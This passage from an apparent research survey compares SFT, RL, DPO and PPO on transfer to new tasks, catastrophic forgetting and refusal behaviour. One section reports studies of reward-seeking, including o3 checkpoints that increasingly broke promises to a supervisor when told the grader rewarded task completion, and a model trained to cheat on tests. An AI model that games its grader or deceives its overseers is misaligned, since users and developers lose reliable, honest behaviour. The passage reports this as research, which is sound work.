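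Results on the card game were more mixed. When the test made face cards worth 5, varied prompts raised Qwen's success rate from 23 to 71 percent and Llama's from 0 to 64. But on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, the two models reached only 7 and 6 percent. None of the varied training prompts had used a value above 10, so the models also had to do arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. Worked reasoning raised both models to 86 percent, compared with 80 and 76 for RL. A fixed prompt therefore explains why the models ignored new rules, but it isn't the main reason that answer-only SFT fails on the original card test.

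The worked reasoning came from another Qwen model already trained with RL on the same task. That model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the correct ones. The result shows that SFT can pass on what RL has found, but it is weaker evidence of what SFT could do without a previous RL run. The RL baseline was also weak in places. On Sokoban with the original commands, Llama solved 43 percent after RL and 99 percent after SFT with both changes, which suggests that better-tuned RL could have done more. RL did better on one of the harder tests, which used five cards instead of four, where Llama scored 37 percent after RL and 23 percent after the best SFT. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

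They tried one remedy relevant to the coverage account, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, either in its parameters or in KL divergence. On these tasks, the penalty improved on plain SFT but helped less with new instructions than varied prompts did, and it could slightly lower scores on the original task.

Several other studies, cited in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also found that models trained without worked reasoning performed or generalized much worse. Most of the work the survey covers favors longer reasoning, but one study found that accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. In that study, the best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models.

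### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

A second reply is that a typical comparison gives both methods the same prompts, but the model generates eight answers to each prompt in RL and learns from only one in SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evened out the number of answers in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science questions, action planning and reasoning in several languages. RL with GRPO raised the average on mathematics from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

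The SFT answers came from two sources, a stronger model (Qwen3 14B) and the RL-trained version of the model itself. With one correct answer per prompt, training on either source raised mathematics performance to about the level of RL, but performance on the other tasks remained lower. Training on the RL-trained model's answers transferred better to those tasks than training on the stronger model's, and a mixture with 70 percent from the RL-trained model transferred best. The researchers then increased the number of answers.

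| SFT data | Approximate size | Average on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per prompt | 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
| As many correct answers as RL produced | 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| As many answers as RL produced, right and wrong | 138,000 | About equal to RL |
| The same number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3 14B | 138,000 | Above RL |

Surprisingly, 98,000 wrong solutions helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many contain correct steps before the mistake. Their check, which separated the effect of more data from that of more computation, supported the same conclusion.

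Some of the measured transfer may be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, the original model scored 9.2, the RL-trained model 45.7, and the model trained on one Qwen3 14B answer per prompt 1.1. Random guessing would score around 10, so a score of 1.1 probably means that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of the responses. Differences on such a test are real differences in usefulness, but they don't show that one model reasons better in a new field.

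To explain the effect of quantity, the researchers had another model label the method used in each solution. This identified 138 methods, most of them rare. A dataset with eight answers per prompt covered more of the rare methods than a dataset with one. On tasks outside mathematics, models trained on the larger datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

They also proved a theorem about a very small transformer with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and each method has its own cue. Training prompts contain all the cues, so any method works, but a test prompt contains only one cue, so only the matching method works. The SFT data use one method very often and the others rarely.

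RL learns all the methods about equally because each earns the same reward, and its error on the test prompts shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$. SFT does equally well if every method the test requires makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers. If each required method makes up at most $1/K$ of them, SFT is right no more than half the time. For $K = 100$, these thresholds would be about 22 percent and 1 percent, but the theorem holds only for large $K$ and doesn't cover shares between the two.

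This theorem idealizes RL by computing the expected reward exactly over all possible answers, whereas a real policy has to sample a rare method before training can reinforce it. The theorem also assumes that the model can map each cue to its answer from the start. So RL's advantage in the theorem comes from rewarding every correct method equally, not from sampling.

The experiments gave consistent results. SFT on a fixed set of answers, mostly from the final RL model, transferred to new tasks as well as online training did. This suggests that the answers contain most of what helps on new tasks, and that a model can learn it without generating them itself. The results don't show that RL is unnecessary, since someone had to train the RL model first.

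### What this implies for DPO and PPO

These experiments all compare SFT with RL on tasks where a program can check the answer. None compares DPO with PPO on the same preference data. Unlike SFT, DPO uses rejected answers and a reference model, which could affect transfer, so we can't infer from SFT's collapse in the navigation task how DPO would have done.

The rewards also differ. A program that checks arithmetic is as reliable on new formulas as on familiar ones, whereas a reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar answers. RL with a checker, like RL with test cases in competitive programming, therefore has an advantage that PPO lacks in ordinary preference training.

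If every prompt in a preference dataset opens with the same instruction, the model may not learn to attend to it under either DPO or PPO, and a test with a different instruction may expose this. Training prompts therefore need to vary in whatever ways the test prompts will. Both methods also need to train on the same number of distinct answers, or the benefit of having more answers could be mistaken for better generalization from online training.

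In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO outscored DPO by less than a point on average. This result bears more directly on the choice between online and offline methods, because PPO and DPO used the same preference pairs and many of the benchmarks tested other skills. The difference is also far smaller than the gaps between SFT and RL when the rules changed.

The best-known study of generalization from preferences is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). It compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. RLHF generalized better than SFT to data unlike the training data, but its answers were less varied. Kirk and colleagues call this a trade-off and recommend choosing a method to suit the application.

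The loss of variety follows from the RLHF objective. Suppose half the people who answer a question about Paris recommend a museum and half recommend a park. SFT trains the model to reproduce that split. If a reward model scores the museum answer 0.2 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the RLHF objective recommends the museum $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the park, or 88 percent of the time. Losing variety may be harmless for a user who wants one good answer, but it is a drawback for brainstorming, or for programming tasks where a model writes many solutions and a test picks out the ones that work.

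In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it should lose just as much variety, but the study didn't include a DPO run to test this. Its results support the claim that RLHF can generalize better than imitating answers, but they don't show whether the advantage comes from the comparisons, the reward model or the sampling.

### When the model learns to please the grader

A high score on a new task doesn't show which strategy the model carried over from training. The model might have learned to do what the user wants, or to work out what the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward. The two strategies can produce identical answers during training, and they also look identical on a test with changed rules if the new grader rewards following the new rules.

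Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and its developers prefer. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, while in the other's, these preferences are swapped. They gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behavior differed. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test or not believe it.

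They applied the method to checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, a version that had no safety training. One task made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding job. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
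| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 points. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed the late checkpoint's behavior, so its honesty had come to depend on its beliefs about the grader. The documents didn't make it more dishonest, since its 87 percent rate of dishonesty was close to its rate before it read any.

The same tendency appeared in questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. In a control where the documents set two other authorities against each other, the effect changed little during training, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests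 was far more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original, shifting by an average of 86 points compared with 33.

This measurement can also fail when a model treats the conflict as a test and sides with the user because it expects evaluators to reward that, as in examples from Højmark and colleagues. The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the blogger vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers had released checkpoints from before and after RL with checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, as do their RL runs, so the result doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it shows that such training doesn't always make a model seek reward.

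The variety of the training tasks may explain the difference between runs. Suppose one run trains on a single kind of task and another spreads the same number of updates over a hundred kinds. In the second run, a habit that works on only one kind of task is reinforced in about 1 percent of the updates, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* shows in a mathematical toy model that, with enough variety in training, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start. If real training behaves like the toy model, the variety that keeps a model from relying on one set of commands could also encourage it to look for the grader behind every task.

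Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, addresses the more general question of why some traits become more common during RL. It introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures responsible, and the researchers tested it on several RL pipelines.

A trait can even spread when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals

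$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z),$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 40 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones end with an offer of further help. If an update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 4/3 and that of each wrong one by 2/3, such offers rise from 30 to 33 percent of all answers, although nobody rewarded them. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, traits that correlated with reward did become more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread at all.

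That last condition suggests one way online and offline training might differ. An online run can amplify only what the policy already does at least occasionally, while a fixed dataset can introduce habits from the people or models that wrote it. But DPO can unintentionally reinforce traits too, if they are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

None of the work on reward-seeking isolates the effect of online sampling. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much RL they received, and there was no offline run for comparison. An experiment could use the documents of Højmark and colleagues on two DPO models, one trained on answers sampled once and the other on answers resampled throughout training, with the same reward model judging both sets of answers. This would show whether fresh samples make a model more attentive to its grader.

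## Measuring what the model forgets

In the navigation task, further SFT made the model lose a skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they measure it by testing a model before and after training on tasks that the training didn't cover. If the coverage account is right, online training should cause less forgetting. Several experiments support this, but nearly all of them compare RL with SFT, not PPO with DPO. Results from late 2026 also suggest that much of the difference comes from the learning rate.

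### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on one new skill at a time: mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools. Under GRPO, the model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts with correct demonstrations, from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

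More training usually brings more learning and more forgetting, so comparing one run of each method could be misleading. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses on the old benchmarks. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

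To find out what predicts forgetting, they turned to a tiny network that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing, and to respond to a picture of a digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). Further training covered only the digits, and forgetting meant losing accuracy on clothing. The best predictor was a KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

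$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

A quadratic curve in this KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variance in the network's forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the weight changes explained between 34 and 58 percent, depending on the measure used. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71 percent.

If distance from the starting model causes forgetting, SFT on labels chosen to minimize that distance should cause little forgetting. In the small network, it caused even less than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. The distribution a model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm, as it did for transfer to new tasks in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

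### Fresh samples or negative examples

Like Tajwar and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues distinguished the effect of fresh samples from the effect of a negative gradient. To see which reduces forgetting, they ran four methods on the chemistry task.

| Method | Source of the answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current policy | No | Low |
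| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

1–0 REINFORCE weights correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, which are resampled throughout training. SimPO paired the SFT demonstrations with wrong answers from an outside model.

SimPO, which uses negative examples, behaved like SFT, while 1–0 REINFORCE, which doesn't use them, behaved like GRPO. This suggests that on-policy sampling, rather than negative examples, protects old abilities. The two on-policy methods also reached the same chemistry accuracy as the offline methods with a smaller KL divergence, so comparing all four at equal KL could have hidden the difference in forgetting.

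SimPO's result is the most relevant to offline preference training because SimPO has a contrastive loss. But unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, so DPO might forget less. Both offline methods also learned from other models' answers, so the experiment can't show whether limiting forgetting requires answers generated during training or only answers from the starting model.

### Why sampling keeps the policy close

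Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The starting model gives A 60 percent of the time, B 20 percent and a wrong answer 20 percent. If an on-policy method drops the wrong answers and keeps the others in proportion, the new policy gives A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. The KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is

$$0.75 \log\frac{0.75}{0.60} + 0.25 \log\frac{0.25}{0.20} = \log 1.25 \approx 0.22$$

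SFT on demonstrations that always give B produces an equally accurate policy at a distance of $\log(1/0.20) \approx 1.61$. Demonstrations that always give A would lead to a distance of 0.51, and a 75–25 mixture would match the on-policy result. How far SFT moves the model thus depends on the source of the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B, which is from the same model family as Qwen3-32B.

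Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the 75–25 policy is the closest of all perfectly accurate policies. They also prove that policy-gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO, converges to the closest accurate policy under idealized conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

The proof assumes that every correct answer earns the same reward, but a reward model rarely scores two answers equally. If it scored B slightly above A and training had no KL penalty, the best policy would always give B, at a distance of 1.61. So in ordinary preference training, fresh samples alone can't guarantee a nearby solution, and the KL penalty matters more than it did in these experiments.

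The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The example and the proof use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, as PPO's penalty does. The forgetting law uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the starting model's answers. This divergence is infinite for both new policies in the example, because each gives zero probability to an answer that the starting model sometimes gave. If each policy instead gave every answer it had dropped a 1 percent probability, as a real network might, the divergences would be about 0.43 and 2.74, in the same order as before.

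So the theorem doesn't strictly prove that RL minimizes the quantity that predicts forgetting. In the small network, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, explaining 96 and 93 percent of the variance, but that may not hold for a language model.

### Replication with a weaker link to KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. These are the changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

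| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 percent to zero. After GRPO, it was 42.0 percent. Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

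*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a similar result for robot-control models, which forgot little when they learned several tasks in turn with RL. Replacing RL with SFT caused catastrophic forgetting, but so did removing any other part of the recipe, so RL alone wasn't enough to prevent it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the answers have to be fresh, a question *RL's Razor* had left open. In their Self-SFT method, the starting model wrote answers once and was then trained on only the correct ones. It still forgot heavily. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. When Qwen models instead wrote new answers before each pass through the data, they matched the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Generating new answers occasionally was enough, as it was with semi-online DPO. This change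 is similar to the step from "sampled once" to "resampled" in the five-run design, but with SFT in place of DPO.

The failure of Self-SFT is surprising, since keeping the model's own correct answers was the solution that changed the model least in the A and B example. In the Llama run on MMLU, Self-SFT reached a KL divergence of 39.3, while GRPO reached 4.1. Self-SFT evidently changed the model much more than was needed to remove its wrong answers. Repeated training on a few fixed answers may have made the model assign too much probability to their exact wording. But SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also used fixed answers, and it caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Those answers came from the policy at many stages of training, which may have helped.

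Across all these runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27 percent of the variance in forgetting. The correlation is weak partly because it pools different tasks. GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 in one model and caused no forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 in another model and caused 14 points of forgetting.

KL also doesn't reliably predict forgetting within a task. In all six combinations of model and task that Chen and colleagues list, GRPO, an RL method, had the smallest KL and forgot the least. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six combinations.

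### The learning rate as a rival explanation

A lower learning rate can remove most of SFT's forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited the most severe case of forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. When they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

On a tool-use task, gentler training settings lowered the new-task score by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 more points of old ability. The new-task test has only 97 questions, so the loss was about one question. A developer who chose settings by the new-task score alone would have picked the model that forgot more. Joshi and colleagues also tested an on-policy alternative to SFT, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that can see the demonstration. This method was less sensitive to its settings, but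 it could also cause a lot of forgetting for a small extra gain.

These results weaken *Retaining by Doing* more than *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the best trade-offs from many settings. Chen and colleagues had tried a tenfold lower learning rate, but with Self-SFT, which then failed to reach the target accuracy even after more passes. Gentle SFT worked in one setting but may not work in all of them.

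Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, more strictly isolated the effect of sampling. A student model with 1 billion parameters learned to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, either on the teacher's answers or on its own current ones. The student's average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times as high. Whether the answers came from the teacher or the student made little difference, though in a finer sweep on arithmetic the teacher's answers usually caused slightly less forgetting.

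The two lines of evidence may be compatible, because a teacher gives the student less freedom than a reward does. In the A and B example, a teacher that always gives B makes the student more likely to answer B, even when the training text is the student's own. A right-or-wrong reward lets the model keep whichever correct answer it already tends to give. Fresh samples may therefore protect old abilities mainly when several answers are equally acceptable. Preference training falls in between, since a reward model ranks answers without requiring a particular one.

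*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to particular tokens. Demonstrations contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability while confidently predicting a different one, and the model's own samples rarely contain such tokens. Leaving them out of SFT nearly eliminated forgetting, without any on-policy data. A low learning rate might help for the same reason, by limiting how much each such token can change the model.

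Theory explains why SFT can make a model forget, but not how much forgetting is unavoidable. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behavior. It proves that SFT on new data alone reaches its optimum only when the old behavior has zero weight. A real run stops before that point, possibly long before if the learning rate is low. In a similar simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL kept the old behavior almost intact, but RL also began to forget when they moved the new behavior further from the starting model.

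### When RL forgets and KL misleads

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial forgetting in vision-language models trained with RL on five recent tasks in turn. With GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score across the tasks fell from 59.3 percent, measured just after it learned each one, to 48.5 percent at the end of the sequence. With SFT, the average fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent, about twice as large a drop. A KL penalty didn't reliably help across model sizes.

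Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures KL on the wrong prompts. What limits forgetting is how far the policy has moved on prompts from the *old* task. If $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens and $\bar D$ the average KL per token from the old policy to the new one on those prompts, then

$$\text{change in old-task reward} \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

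With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, even an average KL of 0.0001 per token allows the average reward to fall by up to 0.22, so the formula rules out a large loss only when the model changes very little. *RL's Razor* uses KL on new-task prompts as a substitute for KL on old-task prompts, which works only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

Other tests of KL have given mixed results. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as later training on mathematics increased the KL, though larger models lost less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), with only six runs per setting, found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another.

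In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that an RL model retained more than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence on the old tasks. They suggest that retention depends on preserving the network's internal circuits. The RL model still used about 68 percent of the attention heads in the circuit they identified in the starting model, compared with 52 percent for the SFT model. However, they studied only one 3-billion-parameter model, and its RL run started from the SFT checkpoint.

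Distance measures other than KL can also fail to predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two models that had drifted almost equally far by one such measure but retained 83 and 95 percent of their earlier performance. A developer can use KL as a warning sign but still has to test the old abilities directly.

### Forgetting under DPO

*CapTrack* (2026) comes closest to comparing online and offline preference training. In preliminary runs, GRPO lowered scores by about 4 percent on average, roughly as much as DPO, and both methods changed the model's abilities less than SFT did. The paper attributes these smaller changes to the pull toward a reference policy in both methods. SimPO lacks this pull, which may be why it caused about as much forgetting as SFT in *RL's Razor*.

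If the reference model provides most of the protection against forgetting, switching from DPO to online training may preserve little more of the model's old abilities. Testing this would require comparing the sampled-once and resampled DPO runs from the five-run design, each trained at several learning rates, and measuring the old abilities at equal reward.

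## Measuring changes in refusal and safety

Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. But unlike skills such as mathematics, refusal can be excessive. For example, refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process makes a chatbot less useful without making it safer.

### Three rates to measure

A safety test needs to measure at least three rates: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it answers them unsafely, and how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful (over-refusal). The first two may not add up to 100 percent, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor unsafe. In an example from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail and the model replies that cocktails are sweet. A program that searches for refusal phrases such as "Sorry,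 I cannot" would count this as a successful attack, while a classifier that searches for dangerous content would count it as safe.

A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first two measures. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO runs that used standard ways of selecting the preference pairs came close to this, reaching 100 percent safety while accuracy on the over-refusal test fell as low as 51.82 percent. To rule this out, *DOG-DPO* (2026) also tests its models on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests with alarming wording, and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

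### How training on refusals can reduce refusal

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −1. At −3 and −6, the chosen answer has kept only $e^{-3}$, or 5 percent, of its starting probability, and the rejected answer has kept 0.25 percent. Other answers must gain the probability these two lose.

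Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house. The starting model gives refusal A 40 percent of the time, refusal B 40 percent and complies 20 percent. An annotator prefers A to B. If DPO ends at log-ratios of −3 for A and −6 for B, the model gives A 2 percent of the time and B 0.1 percent, and it complies 98 percent of the time.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace this likelihood displacement to pairs whose two answers are too similar. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token. A language model scores each next token by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token. A DPO update moves the state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors share cancels out.

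Imagine that these vectors are single numbers, −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", an update moves the state by $1 - 2 = -1$. The scores of the three words change by +1, −1 and −2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained two points on "No", which makes it 7.4 times as likely relative to "No" as before. (This sketch leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which would help "No".)

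Razin and colleagues saw this in real models when they ran DPO on a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it, so the meaning stayed the same. They call the first outcome catastrophic and the second benign.

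One experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model identified the refusals. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal, and if both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. After training on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

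For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contrasted two similar responses, such as "No" and "Never". Catastrophic displacement occurred even though the models had written all the answers themselves, which shows that starting with on-policy data doesn't prevent it.

But this experiment used a "sampled once" design. If the researchers had kept sampling during training, the policy would soon have produced compliant answers, the judge would have ranked them below refusals, and training would have made them less likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show that online DPO would fail in the same way. A resampled run on the same prompts would show how much of the damage this correction prevents.

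### Predicting and preventing the fall

Razin and colleagues derived a score that identifies risky pairs before training. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

If $H_c$ is (3, 1), a rejected answer at (3, 2) scores 1, and one at (−1, 2) scores −11. The first pair is more similar and should cause more displacement.

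To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of similarity. The chosen answers gained probability when scores were low, but lost more and more as scores rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

Keeping only the 5 percent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

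DPO also avoided the problem when it used SORRY-Bench's own answers, which came from a range of other models and had human labels. Here, training on off-policy pairs with a clear contrast produced safer models than training on on-policy pairs without one. But all the prompts were unsafe, so the higher refusal rates don't show that the filtered models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

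Later work also found that the choice of pairs matters. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs made Llama 3.1 8B safer than DPO on the larger original dataset. *More is Less* (2025) notes that when one model writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones, the model trained on them can learn to favor superficial features such as length and formatting.

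*Rethinking DPO* (2025) changes the loss instead of the data. Its method, Bounded-DPO, guarantees a lower bound on the probability of the chosen answer and outperformed DPO and two earlier fixes. The paper leaves online and iterative DPO to future work.

### Displacement with fresh samples

The mechanism behind displacement also operates in online training. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a milder form of displacement in GRPO. For each mathematics problem, a model generated eight answers and received one GRPO update. The researchers measured how the probability of the correct answers had changed, then restored the original weights before the next problem.

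On some problems, the correct answers became only slightly more likely, or became less likely. The wrong answers to these problems were often nearly right. GRPO penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally, including the steps it shares with a correct one. When the researchers ignored the wrong answers, the probability of correct answers rose much more, often several times as much.

Full training without the wrong answers lowered average accuracy by 1.3 percent, so slow growth in the probability of correct answers isn't always a bad sign. Deng and colleagues did better by reducing the penalty only on the most damaging tokens.

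The problem can be worse when the model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that displacement accelerated during GRPO training of search agents until training collapsed. Neither paper studied refusals, so they show only that displacement can still happen with fresh samples. In Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs, chosen answers lost hardly any probability.

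### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Evaluation models not used in training scored the results. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released.

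| Training of Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
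| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

PPO reached nearly perfect safety even when it started from the general SFT model, whose answers differed most from those in the dataset. DPO's results depended much more on its starting model and its data.

Removing pairs in which both the chosen and rejected answers were unsafe made the DPO model safer and more helpful. Removing pairs of two safe answers improved safety again but lowered helpfulness by 5.3 points, which makes sense because only these pairs rewarded helpfulness. Xu and colleagues attribute the safety gains to cleaner data. Likelihood displacement could also explain them, since the pairs that reduced refusal in *Unintentional Unalignment* contained either two refusals or two non-refusals.

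Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety, though both its new answers and its new labels may have contributed. PPO scored 7.4 points higher on helpfulness when both started from the same SFT model. Iterative DPO may have taught the model to refuse bluntly, but the experiment didn't test harmless requests separately to check this. Results were similar with Llama 1, where PPO gave safe answers 98.6 percent of the time and iterative DPO 100 percent, and PPO was again more helpful.

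### Safety after training for something else

Developers often train a model on mathematics or general preferences and want its refusals to stay as they were. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RL with checkable rewards makes this possible. They treat an answer as following one of several lines of reasoning. If a line is correct with probability $g$ and safe with probability $s$, the best policy under a KL penalty changes the average safety by

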